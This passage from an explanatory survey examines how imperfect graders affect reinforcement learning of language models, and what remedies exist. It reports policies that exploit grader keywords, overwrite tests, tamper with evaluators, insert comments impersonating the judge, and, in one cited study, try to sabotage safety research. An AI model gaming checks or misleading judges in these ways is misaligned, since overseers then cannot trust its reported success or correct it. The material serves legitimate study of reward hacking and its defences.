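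To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while randomly flipping test verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But the runs did not all finish at the same level, and in a limited run the type of error matters as well as J. According to Gupta and Joshi's table of results, at J = 0.3 the final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without added errors.

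Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite show that the effect of wrong rewards depends heavily on the model. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was 0.4. Completely random rewards have a J of zero, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same test when trained on them, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. The training algorithm may have strengthened useful habits that the model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before.

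### Why more compute did not close the gap

If random errors only slow learning, a team could make up for a poor grader by using more compute for training. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026). They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and varied each error rate from 0% to 50%. They varied compute by having the models write 8, 16 or 32 answers per question.

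More answers helped at every level of noise but did not close the gap with an error-free grader. The team fitted a formula to the larger model's final accuracy. By this formula, having both error rates at 40% lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. Each doubling of the number of answers adds 3.4 points, so going from 8 answers to 32 recovers only about 7 of the 18.

In a separate set of runs with equal error rates, the larger model did better with 64 answers per question and 30% errors than with 4 answers and no errors. Extra compute can therefore outweigh noise when the noisy run is compared with a small enough error-free run.

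Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more damage than false positives, but their fitted formula supports this only weakly. It predicts that, with no false positives, accuracy is highest when the grader rejects about 27% of right answers. Rejecting that many right answers is unlikely to really improve accuracy. The team ran each combination only once, and a simple curve may fit the results poorly at low error rates.

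The experiment also doesn't directly contradict Rad and colleagues. Their basic result concerns training for more steps with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of answers per question, went through the data once and included a small penalty. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, a policy trained with such a penalty settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J. Longer training alone may therefore not close the gap, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Since penalties and limited budgets are common in practice, a noisy grader can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

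### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Many grader errors are systematic. A checker that rejects an unusual format will reject it every time, and a policy can learn to avoid that format. The policy can also learn to produce whatever makes a wrong answer pass. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is easy to check. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect grader and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO. Both models solved roughly 20% of the sums before training.

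| Error added to the grader | Qwen, final accuracy | OLMo, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
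| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums, because only right answers could earn a reward.

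Systematic false positives had worse effects. When the grader accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer in a group then had the same reward, so learning stopped. This is a *plateau*, where the policy has improved but stops short of what it could have learned.

The two keywords led to different results because they changed the policy's behaviour in different ways. After opening with "Certainly", the policy worked through the sum properly, but with "python" it started writing Python code and then gave an arbitrary answer, such as −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. Once every answer contains the keyword, every answer passes and fitting error is zero. At the accuracies in the table, Qwen's reference error would then be about 36 points with "Certainly" and 99 points with "python".

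The rule for random errors fails here. A grader that accepts a keyword never rejects a right answer, so ρ⁻ is zero and J = 1 − ρ⁺ can't be negative. Under the rule, the policy should never get worse, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from about 20% to almost nothing when the keyword was "python". The rule assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but those containing the keyword always pass, and training makes them more common. As the keyword spreads, ρ⁺ approaches 1 and J approaches 0, so even a policy that still solves some sums has less and less to learn from.

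### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

To find out which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*. They gave the untrained model's answers their correct rewards, calculated each answer's advantage and averaged the advantages of the answers that contained the trigger:

C(trigger) = average true advantage of answers containing the trigger

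If C is positive, answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. The team then carried out about 60 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show how the starting frequency and the conditional advantage work together:

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
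| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases, "Let me verify" and "Reason step by", have almost the same conditional advantage, but the first did no visible harm while the second destroyed the policy's accuracy. "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to appear in wrong answers, so training on correct answers made it rarer still. "Reason step by" was common enough to earn false rewards early on, and the policy ended up repeating the instructions, which contain that phrase, instead of solving the sum. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with good answers even when they were fairly rare, and led to plateaus.

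A single error rate leaves out both factors. The team showed this by comparing a grader that accepted approximate answers on either side of the right one with a grader that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial false-positive rate was lower. But it produced worse policies, probably because it rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

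The result can also differ between policies trained with the same grader. When the team repeated the "python" experiment with a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word, and training went much as it did with a perfect grader.

Other measurements taken before training can be more informative. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security rule allows or blocks an action. Each decision depends on some of ten features, such as the user's role, and the team could calculate exactly which ones mattered. They trained the model against various flawed graders and recorded the true score at every step.

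One flawed grader checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Citing nearly every feature satisfies this check, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The score from this grader reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact grader, the true score rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

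A grader that misread each feature 15% of the time did similar damage, and the true score ended at 0.678. But this grader's scores were lower than the true ones. Two graders can therefore harm a policy about equally even when their reference errors have opposite signs.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. They also did a short trial run to see how often all rewards in a group were equal. Together, these measurements predicted the kind of failure but not its size. In the original experiments, the true score was 0.218 lower with the padding grader than with the exact grader. When the team repeated the experiments with different software and several model configurations, the difference ranged from 0.017 to 0.096.

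### An experiment with real test suites

Researchers deliberately put errors into most of the graders above. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead used errors that already existed in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing the extra ones. Each set of tests was used in five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing them in writing before collecting the data.

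The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points because they accepted many programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs, which made up 8.8% of the policy's output in those runs, and found that only 47.6% were actually wrong. In other cases, the extra tests were faulty, used invalid inputs, required a particular convention or timed out. Wrong programs that passed the original tests therefore made up about 4% of the policy's output, roughly half of what the difference in reward suggests.

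On held-out problems, the policy trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that a difference below 1.5 points would count as acceptable. That margin is generous, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, a second set of short problems. Even so, the interval rules out a collapse like the one Egashira and colleagues observed.

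False positives didn't grow either. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to establish a trend. Zhang then ran two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth. This is fairly strong evidence against growth in one model, but the test on the other would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

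The wrong programs seem to have come from mistakes the models were already making. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems where this happened more often also tended to produce more false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For 9 of 11 problems with persistent false positives, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' falsely accepted programs as among the trained models'.

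Training could have reinforced some of these mistakes. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. In other groups, wrong programs that passed received the same reward as correct ones.

### Whether a policy can find and repeat an error

The two experiments gave different results mainly because their errors differ in how easily a policy can repeat them. A policy rewarded for the keyword "Certainly" on one sum can use it on all the others, but a bug that passes the tests for one MBPP problem usually doesn't help with the next. The problem with the most truly wrong programs had 55 of them, and no two were the same, so the policy had not settled on one program that it could repeat.

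Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The weak rubric judge in the previous section also fits this pattern, since an answer that covers only part of a criterion can earn credit on many questions.

Zhang's runs were also short. The published counts imply that each 400-step run graded about 6,400 programs. With eight programs per group, each problem came up only about three times, so the policy had little chance to learn a bug specific to one problem. Egashira and colleagues graded 128,000 answers per run. Model size is a less likely explanation for the difference. Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model was only slightly larger than Zhang's, and they saw the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter model. But a larger model trained for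 longer might find shortcuts in code that Zhang's models never tried.

Code graders can also have errors that a policy can exploit on every task. If a policy can overwrite the tests, it doesn't need to find a different bug for each problem. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on example solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those solutions overwrote the tests. Two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success collapsed. Wu and Tang found that Phi-4-mini, another small model, eventually tampered with its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

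Some errors are consistent but give the policy nothing to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as more answers were replaced, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%, without the sudden collapse that "python" caused.

### When the wrong share of accepted outputs grows

Moya and colleagues give a mathematical condition under which false positives become a larger share of the answers the grader accepts. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every right answer, and they treat training as a smooth climb towards higher average reward. Let p be the share of answers the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

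The answers fall into three groups: right, falsely accepted and rejected. For each group, let s be the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the group's probability fastest. A longer s means that the same small change has a larger proportional effect. (Formally, s is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability.) Raising the share of accepted answers is the same as lowering the share of rejected ones, so there are two ways to write the direction g in which training moves the policy:

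g = p[(1 − q)s_right + q s_false] = −(1 − p)s_rejected

Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p and the second by p, then adding them, gives

g = p(1 − p)[(s_right − s_rejected) + q(s_false − s_right)]

The wrong share grows if a step along g raises the probability of false positives proportionally more than that of right answers. This happens when the dot product of s_false − s_right with g is positive, or

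(s_false − s_right) · (s_right − s_rejected) + q|s_false − s_right|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term *leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour false positives over right answers. It can also be negative, in which case it holds false positives back. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It arises because false positives contribute to training in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so it increases with q if everything else stays the same.

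The condition is easier to interpret when s_right and s_false are at right angles, so that learning to produce one kind of answer doesn't directly affect the other. It then reduces to

q|s_false|² > (1 − q)|s_right|²

If the two directions are equally long, the share of wrong answers grows only when more than half of the accepted answers are already wrong. If s_false is three times as long as the other direction, the share grows when more than 10% of the accepted answers are already wrong.

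This may help explain why keywords spread and MBPP bugs did not. The direction for a group is an average over its answers. Wrong answers that use the same keyword push the policy in similar directions, so their average is large. The average is small for wrong programs with unrelated bugs, because they push the policy in different directions that partly cancel out. In Zhang's runs about 15% of the rewarded programs were false positives, which may have been too few for such a weak push to make them more common. Nobody has measured these directions in either experiment, and the theory leaves out GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group.

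The condition applies to one moment in training. All three directions change as the policy changes, so the wrong share can fall early in training and grow later.

### Cheating by frontier models

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than those companies release. Researchers at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. For example, it tried to sabotage safety research.

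Reference error on the coding tasks would not measure this wider harm, because it covers only the outputs that the coding grader scores. The result may not apply to every false positive. The model in Anthropic's study knew about the cheating methods and used them, but Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating in the wrong MBPP programs. Zhang did not test whether rewarding such mistakes leads to other misbehaviour.

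Frontier models also differ in how often they cheat. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which scripts graded how 13 of these models used tools. The models exploited flaws in the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. How often a model cheats also depends on the graders, since hardening them cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged.

These rates measure behaviour, not its cause in training. A model may cheat often because its graders rewarded cheating, or because of its other training data, later safety training or the way it responds to these particular tasks. Separating these causes would require training the same model with and without the faulty graders, as Zhang did on a small scale.

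## Measuring and reducing the two errors separately

A team can track fitting error by watching the grader's average score in the training log. The log doesn't show reference error, so measuring it requires a second check on the same outputs. The two errors also need different remedies, and some remedies for fitting error make reference error worse.

### Why the training log cannot reveal reference error

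Moya and colleagues prove this limit by comparing two definitions of a correct answer that both agree with every verdict the grader gives. The earlier sorting task is a simple example. Its only test checks that the list 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3. Suppose one team wants a function that sorts any list, while another only needs that one list sorted. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 is wrong for the first team and right for the second. Both teams train the same starting policy with the same test, algorithm and random seed.

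1. The two runs start from the same policy, so their logs are identical at the start.
2. If the logs match up to some step, the algorithm draws the same prompt and the policy writes the same program, because neither depends on what the team wants.
3. The test gives that program the same verdict in both runs, so the algorithm makes the same update and the logs still match.
4. By repetition, the logs match for the whole of training.
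5. A monitor that reads only the log therefore gives both teams the same answer. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong for the team that needs one list sorted. If it stays silent, it misses the other team's wrong programs.

A monitor that makes random choices does no better, because it raises the alarm equally often in both cases.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help identify which ones. For any accepted answer, two definitions of correctness can fit every verdict and still disagree about that answer. Under at least one of them, the monitor will be wrong at least half the time. No adjustment to training that uses only the log can guarantee fewer false positives without also losing right answers. If the right answers and the false positives were swapped, the log would look the same, but an update that had helped would now do harm. The usual penalty for moving away from the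 starting policy has the same limitation, because it depends only on the policy and the grader.

The proof assumes a fixed pass/fail grader that accepts every right answer, a fixed set of prompts, and no other knowledge of correctness. Allowing the grader to reject some right answers doesn't help the monitor, since even more definitions of correctness would then fit the log. The assumption of no other knowledge matters most in practice, because a monitor can work if it uses knowledge of the task. For example, anyone who knows the task is sorting can read a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 and see that it is wrong. Even the self-internalization gap described earlier uses such knowledge, because it relies on the policy's understanding of the rubric's text.

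### Choosing a second reference

| Second reference | Suitable for | Errors it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | Programs with many checkable inputs | Faulty tests, invalid inputs, cases nobody thought of |
| Running the output beside a known fix | Patches to existing code | Counts valid alternatives as wrong; inherits mistakes in the fix |
| A stronger model or a panel | Open-ended answers | Shares some of the training judge's mistakes |
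| Human audit | Anything a specialist can assess | Disagreement between reviewers; small samples |

A second reference also needs checking, because it can be wrong too. As earlier sections reported, fewer than half of the MBPP programs that failed Zhang's extra tests were really wrong, and maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

Running patches beside a known fix is inexpensive. Rajan spent $45.88, or about five cents per patch, on model calls to write the comparison scripts for the 873 SWE-smith patches. Deciding which differences matter is harder, as the disagreements between Rajan's two reviewing models showed. The software around the check can also fail without warning. One of Rajan's early scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the code and ran the tests anyway, so Rajan replaced it with one that stops when a patch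 doesn't apply in full.

A team can also test a grader by corrupting correct outputs, even before collecting any wrong ones from a policy. Rajan made 780 corrupted outputs for Terminal-Bench-Science, with changes such as scaling numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the minima were not numbers. The method exposed five loose graders, and models that attacked the benchmark had found none of them. However, artificial errors don't show how often a policy would make the same mistakes.

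For open-ended answers, a stronger AI judge is often the only practical second reference. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second reference. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, so they ran it only once every 20 training steps.

The team looks at whether the two judges' scores move apart, not at the size of the gap between them. If the stronger judge is always ten points too strict, its whole curve is ten points lower, but this can't make the curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. A judge whose strictness varies with the policy's style could produce that pattern, so the team also checked which criteria the judges disagreed on. The comparison fails when both judges wrongly give high scores to the same answers, as happened with the fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment,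 because both curves then rise together.

### Finding which error caused a failure

To find out why a policy disappoints, a team can score the same outputs with the grader and the second reference, at the start and at the end of training:

1. Pick a random sample of tasks that were not in the training set, and save the answers of the starting policy and the final policy.
2. Run both checks on every answer and count how often they agree and disagree.
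3. Have a person or a third check review the disagreements, and correct the counts wherever the second reference was wrong. Review some of the agreements too, because mistakes that both checks share can only be found there.
4. Compare the change in the grader's score with the change in estimated true success.

In this invented example, the sample contains 200 answers at each point:

| | Start | End |
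|---|---|---|
| Both checks accept | 70 | 96 |
| Only the grader accepts (false positives) | 6 | 60 |
| Only the second reference accepts (false negatives) | 14 | 4 |
| Both checks reject | 110 | 40 |
| Score under the grader, G | 38% | 78% |
| Estimated true success, T | 42% | 50% |
| Reference error, G − T | −4 points | +28 points |

The grader's score rose by 40 points, 8 from higher true success and 32 from the change in reference error. The remaining fitting error is 22 points if some policy could pass every task, but 30% of the answers are already wrong and still pass, so this team should repair the grader before training further. With 200 answers, the final reference error of 28 points has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, even if the second reference makes no mistakes.

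If G had stayed at 38% with few disagreements, that would have meant the policy had not learned the task. If many answers at the end had passed only the second reference, that would have meant the grader was rejecting good answers. With a rubric, the team needs one comparison against a stronger judge that uses the same rubric and another against a judge without it, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, to separate the judge's error from the rubric's.

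When checking every answer against the second reference is impractical, a team can check random samples of the accepted and rejected answers, then weight the results by the size of each group. Checking only accepted answers would miss every false negative. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting both the best and final checkpoints, since true success may have peaked in the middle of the run.

### Matching remedies to errors

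| Remedy | What it reduces | Tested in training? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training, exploration, optimiser changes | Fitting error | Yes | Compute |
| Noise correction | Signal lost to random grader errors | Yes | Estimating the error rates |
| Repaired tests | False positives in test suites | Rarely | Writing and running new tests |
| Stronger or hardened judges | The judge's errors | Yes | More computation per verdict, or retraining the judge |
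| Rubrics refined on strong answers | Rubric errors among the best answers | Yes | Collecting and comparing strong answers |
| Rubric dropout | Exploitation of single criteria | Yes | No extra judge calls |
| Debate | The judge's errors on the policy's answers | Yes, on mathematics | More training steps |
| Audit-based correction | False positives | Yes, on one small task | Correct labels for many accepted answers |

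If both checks show that the policy is failing tasks, the team needs better optimisation. It can train for longer, sample more answers per problem to find rare successes, or change the algorithm, for example to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out groups in which every answer has the same reward. All these methods reinforce false positives as readily as right answers. Wider exploration also gives the policy more chances to find an exploitable error.

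### Correcting for random noise

Random grader errors weaken the training signal by the factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ from the previous section. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to restore the signal. The *backward correction* replaces each reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / J

With a false-positive rate ρ⁺ of 10% and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ of 20%, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. The average reward is then exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect grader. But the correction requires knowing both rates, and dividing by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ makes individual rewards very noisy when J is small.

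The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It multiplies the update from each accepted answer by ρ⁻ and the update from each rejected answer by ρ⁻ − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. The updates from right answers cancel out on average, while wrong answers get an average weight of −0.7, so the policy moves away from wrong answers. The team estimates ρ⁻ during training by having a small model recheck a sample of the rejected answers.

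In GRPO runs with artificial errors at those rates, both corrections recovered most of the accuracy that four models had lost on six mathematics tests. Gupta and Joshi report smaller gains, of 1.2 to 2.8 points, with a real rule-based checker.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the formulas. GRPO standardises rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which would entirely cancel a backward correction applied beforehand. Gupta and Joshi describe the corrections as acting after that step, but Cai and colleagues describe in an appendix correcting the rewards before standardising them.

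Neither correction can handle an exploitable error. Both use only the verdict, so a wrong answer that passes because of a keyword gets the same corrected reward as a right one. They also assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Gupta and Joshi report that in the earlier experiment, which used the model's own wrong answers as references, the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates.

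### Repairing tests

Once a team knows which wrong programs pass the tests, it can write new tests that reject them. It can use a static audit like Zhang's, which predicts where tests will reward wrong code, to decide which test suites to repair first.

Rajan had a model write new tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each meant to reject a particular wrong patch. A gate ran every test on the reference fix and discarded those that the fix failed. The fix failed 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result, which is the 61.9% given earlier. Faults in these 65 tests included a wrong import path and a check that reversed the function's documented behaviour.

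Having an AI judge read the tests was less reliable than running them. In a run without the gate, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were fully repaired. Rajan then ran the tests on the reference fixes and the wrong patches, and found that only one task was fully repaired. The gate removes tests that reject the reference fix, but it can't remove tests that accept everything. In three runs with the gate, Rajan could check 42 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch by running the test, and in 16 of those cases the test had let the patch through. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a better result, 9 of 11 tasks repaired for $3.60, but that figure comes from the first version of Rajan's paper and relied on the judge's verdicts.

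Later repairs had to pass a stricter check, which required the new test to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong patch. Rajan produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data and for all 9 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, where the whole audit cost $2.51. Such a test may still reject a correct patch that differs from the reference fix. On eight DeepSWE tasks, the new tests rejected 31 of 437 patches that had previously passed. A review had confirmed that 12 of the 31 were wrong, and nobody had reviewed the other 19.

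Rajan didn't train a policy on the repaired tests, but the paper cites Arctic-SWE, a 2026 project that strengthened the tests in three training sets and reported gains from training on them. In Zhang's experiment with short Python problems, however, any improvement from training a policy with far more tests was small enough to be explained by chance. Repairing tests is likely to matter most where the policy would otherwise learn to exploit the gaps in them.

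### Improving judges and rubrics

A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test may do little to improve the model trained with it. Gupta and Joshi describe a trained answer checker, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points. Another design, TinyV, calls a small model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Its developers didn't report how often it accepts wrong answers.

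Developers can also train a judge to resist known exploits. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers found short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. The average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that occurred with the original judge happened again. But a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judge accepted about 9% to 31% of the time.

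For rubrics, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes about the best answers do most of the damage. Their argument starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under that penalty satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the reward appears in an exponent, a well-trained policy writes almost nothing but high-reward answers. The order in which the grader ranks bad answers then hardly matters.

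Suppose an answer's true quality is its percentile among the starting policy's answers, and β is 0.01. With a perfect grader, the trained policy's answers are at the 99th percentile on average. If the grader ranks the best tenth of answers in reverse order, the average drops to the 91st percentile. Reversing the worst tenth instead makes no noticeable difference. The theory assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards, so it doesn't cover exploits unrelated to quality, such as adding keywords.

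To make a rubric better at separating strong answers, the team had GPT-4.1 write one for each prompt. They then scored a pool of answers from other strong models, asked GPT-4.1 how the top two differed, added the difference to the rubric and repeated. In a medical example, two answers tied until the team added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics from each stage. On medical questions, its win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with the fully refined ones. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got rapidly worse, while those trained on refined rubrics declined later. HealthBench scores rose from 0.300 to 0.351. These scores are better evidence than the win rates because they use physicians' rubrics, whereas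 GPT-4.1 both wrote the training rubrics and judged the wins.

Even the refined rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference in only 47.9% of comparisons between strong answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. The method may also do little about the shortage of penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics, because comparing strong answers led to fewer new penalties than comparing weaker ones.

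Yang and colleagues propose *rubric dropout*, which keeps the rubric unchanged but ignores a random 30% or 50% of its criteria for each prompt at each training step. It scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. If a policy learns to open every answer with a tidy summary because this satisfies "well organised", the summary earns a reward only at the steps where that criterion counts. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its advantage whichever ones are dropped.

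In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% dropout | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
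| 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. The team ran each condition only once, and its explanation of why dropout works is still a hypothesis.

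Many rubrics include nearly the same criterion twice. If each of the two is dropped independently at half the steps, both are missing at only a quarter of the steps. Dropping them together removes the requirement at half the steps, and this version improved the stronger judge's scores further. Neither version can add a requirement that the rubric lacks, such as a check on drug doses.

### Debate training

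Google DeepMind's debate training gives the judge a critic's argument to read alongside each solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), where RLAIF means reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model learns to be both generator and critic. The generator solves a mathematics problem, then the critic reads the solution and writes a short argument that the answer is wrong. The judge, a weaker model that doesn't change during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. After training, only the generator's first answer is used, so the critic doesn't need to run.

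The team used the known right answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that rewarded the model using them. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% in the comparison run, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the comparison run.

Debate's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. As training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell with the judge alone. Without debate, the judge's verdicts also became less and less related to correctness. This matters for tasks without known answers, where a team can't tell when to stop training. The policy trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions did this, and the judge's written evaluations had shrunk from about 3,000 words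 to 500.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its arguments grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. The limit may also stop it from explaining a subtle error properly.

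Kenton and colleagues also tried an even weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. With this judge, letting the generator reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the ordinary judge. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up exploitation, and critics that weren't trained alongside the generator gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

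Debate takes longer to train because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trains the generator's solutions. The limit that Moya and colleagues proved still applies, because debate adds no correctness labels. Debate works only to the extent that the judge can recognise a real flaw once the critic has pointed it out, which may be harder for open-ended tasks than for mathematics.

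### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues add the missing labels directly. An *audit* reveals whether an accepted answer is really right, and the algorithm uses the audited false positives to change the direction of training. Let g again be the direction in which training moves the policy to raise the acceptance rate, and v the direction that raises the probability of the audited false positives fastest. Moving against v makes those answers rarer, but it can also make right answers rarer if they have features in common. The team therefore removes the part of v that lies along g:

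correction = −λ [v − (v · g / |g|²) g]

where λ sets the strength. This correction is at right angles to g, so for a small step it leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Since accepted answers are either right or false positives, any probability that the correction takes from false positives must go to right answers.

To test the method, the team trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. With ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the final policy's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well, with 95.2% correct.

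Copying the hint is a single exploit that works on every prompt, so auditing some answers shows how to correct the rest. The correction would have much less to generalise from if the false positives had unrelated bugs. The method's guarantee also assumes that the grader never rejects a right answer and that the audits cover every kind of false positive the policy writes. As the policy changes, old audits may no longer match its mistakes, and the estimated direction becomes noisy when audits are rare. At commercial scale, a run with a million accepted answers would need 250,000 audits even at the lowest rate tested. Occasionally using a correct grader is not an easy substitute, because preventing a collapse in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues took a correct grader at every second step.

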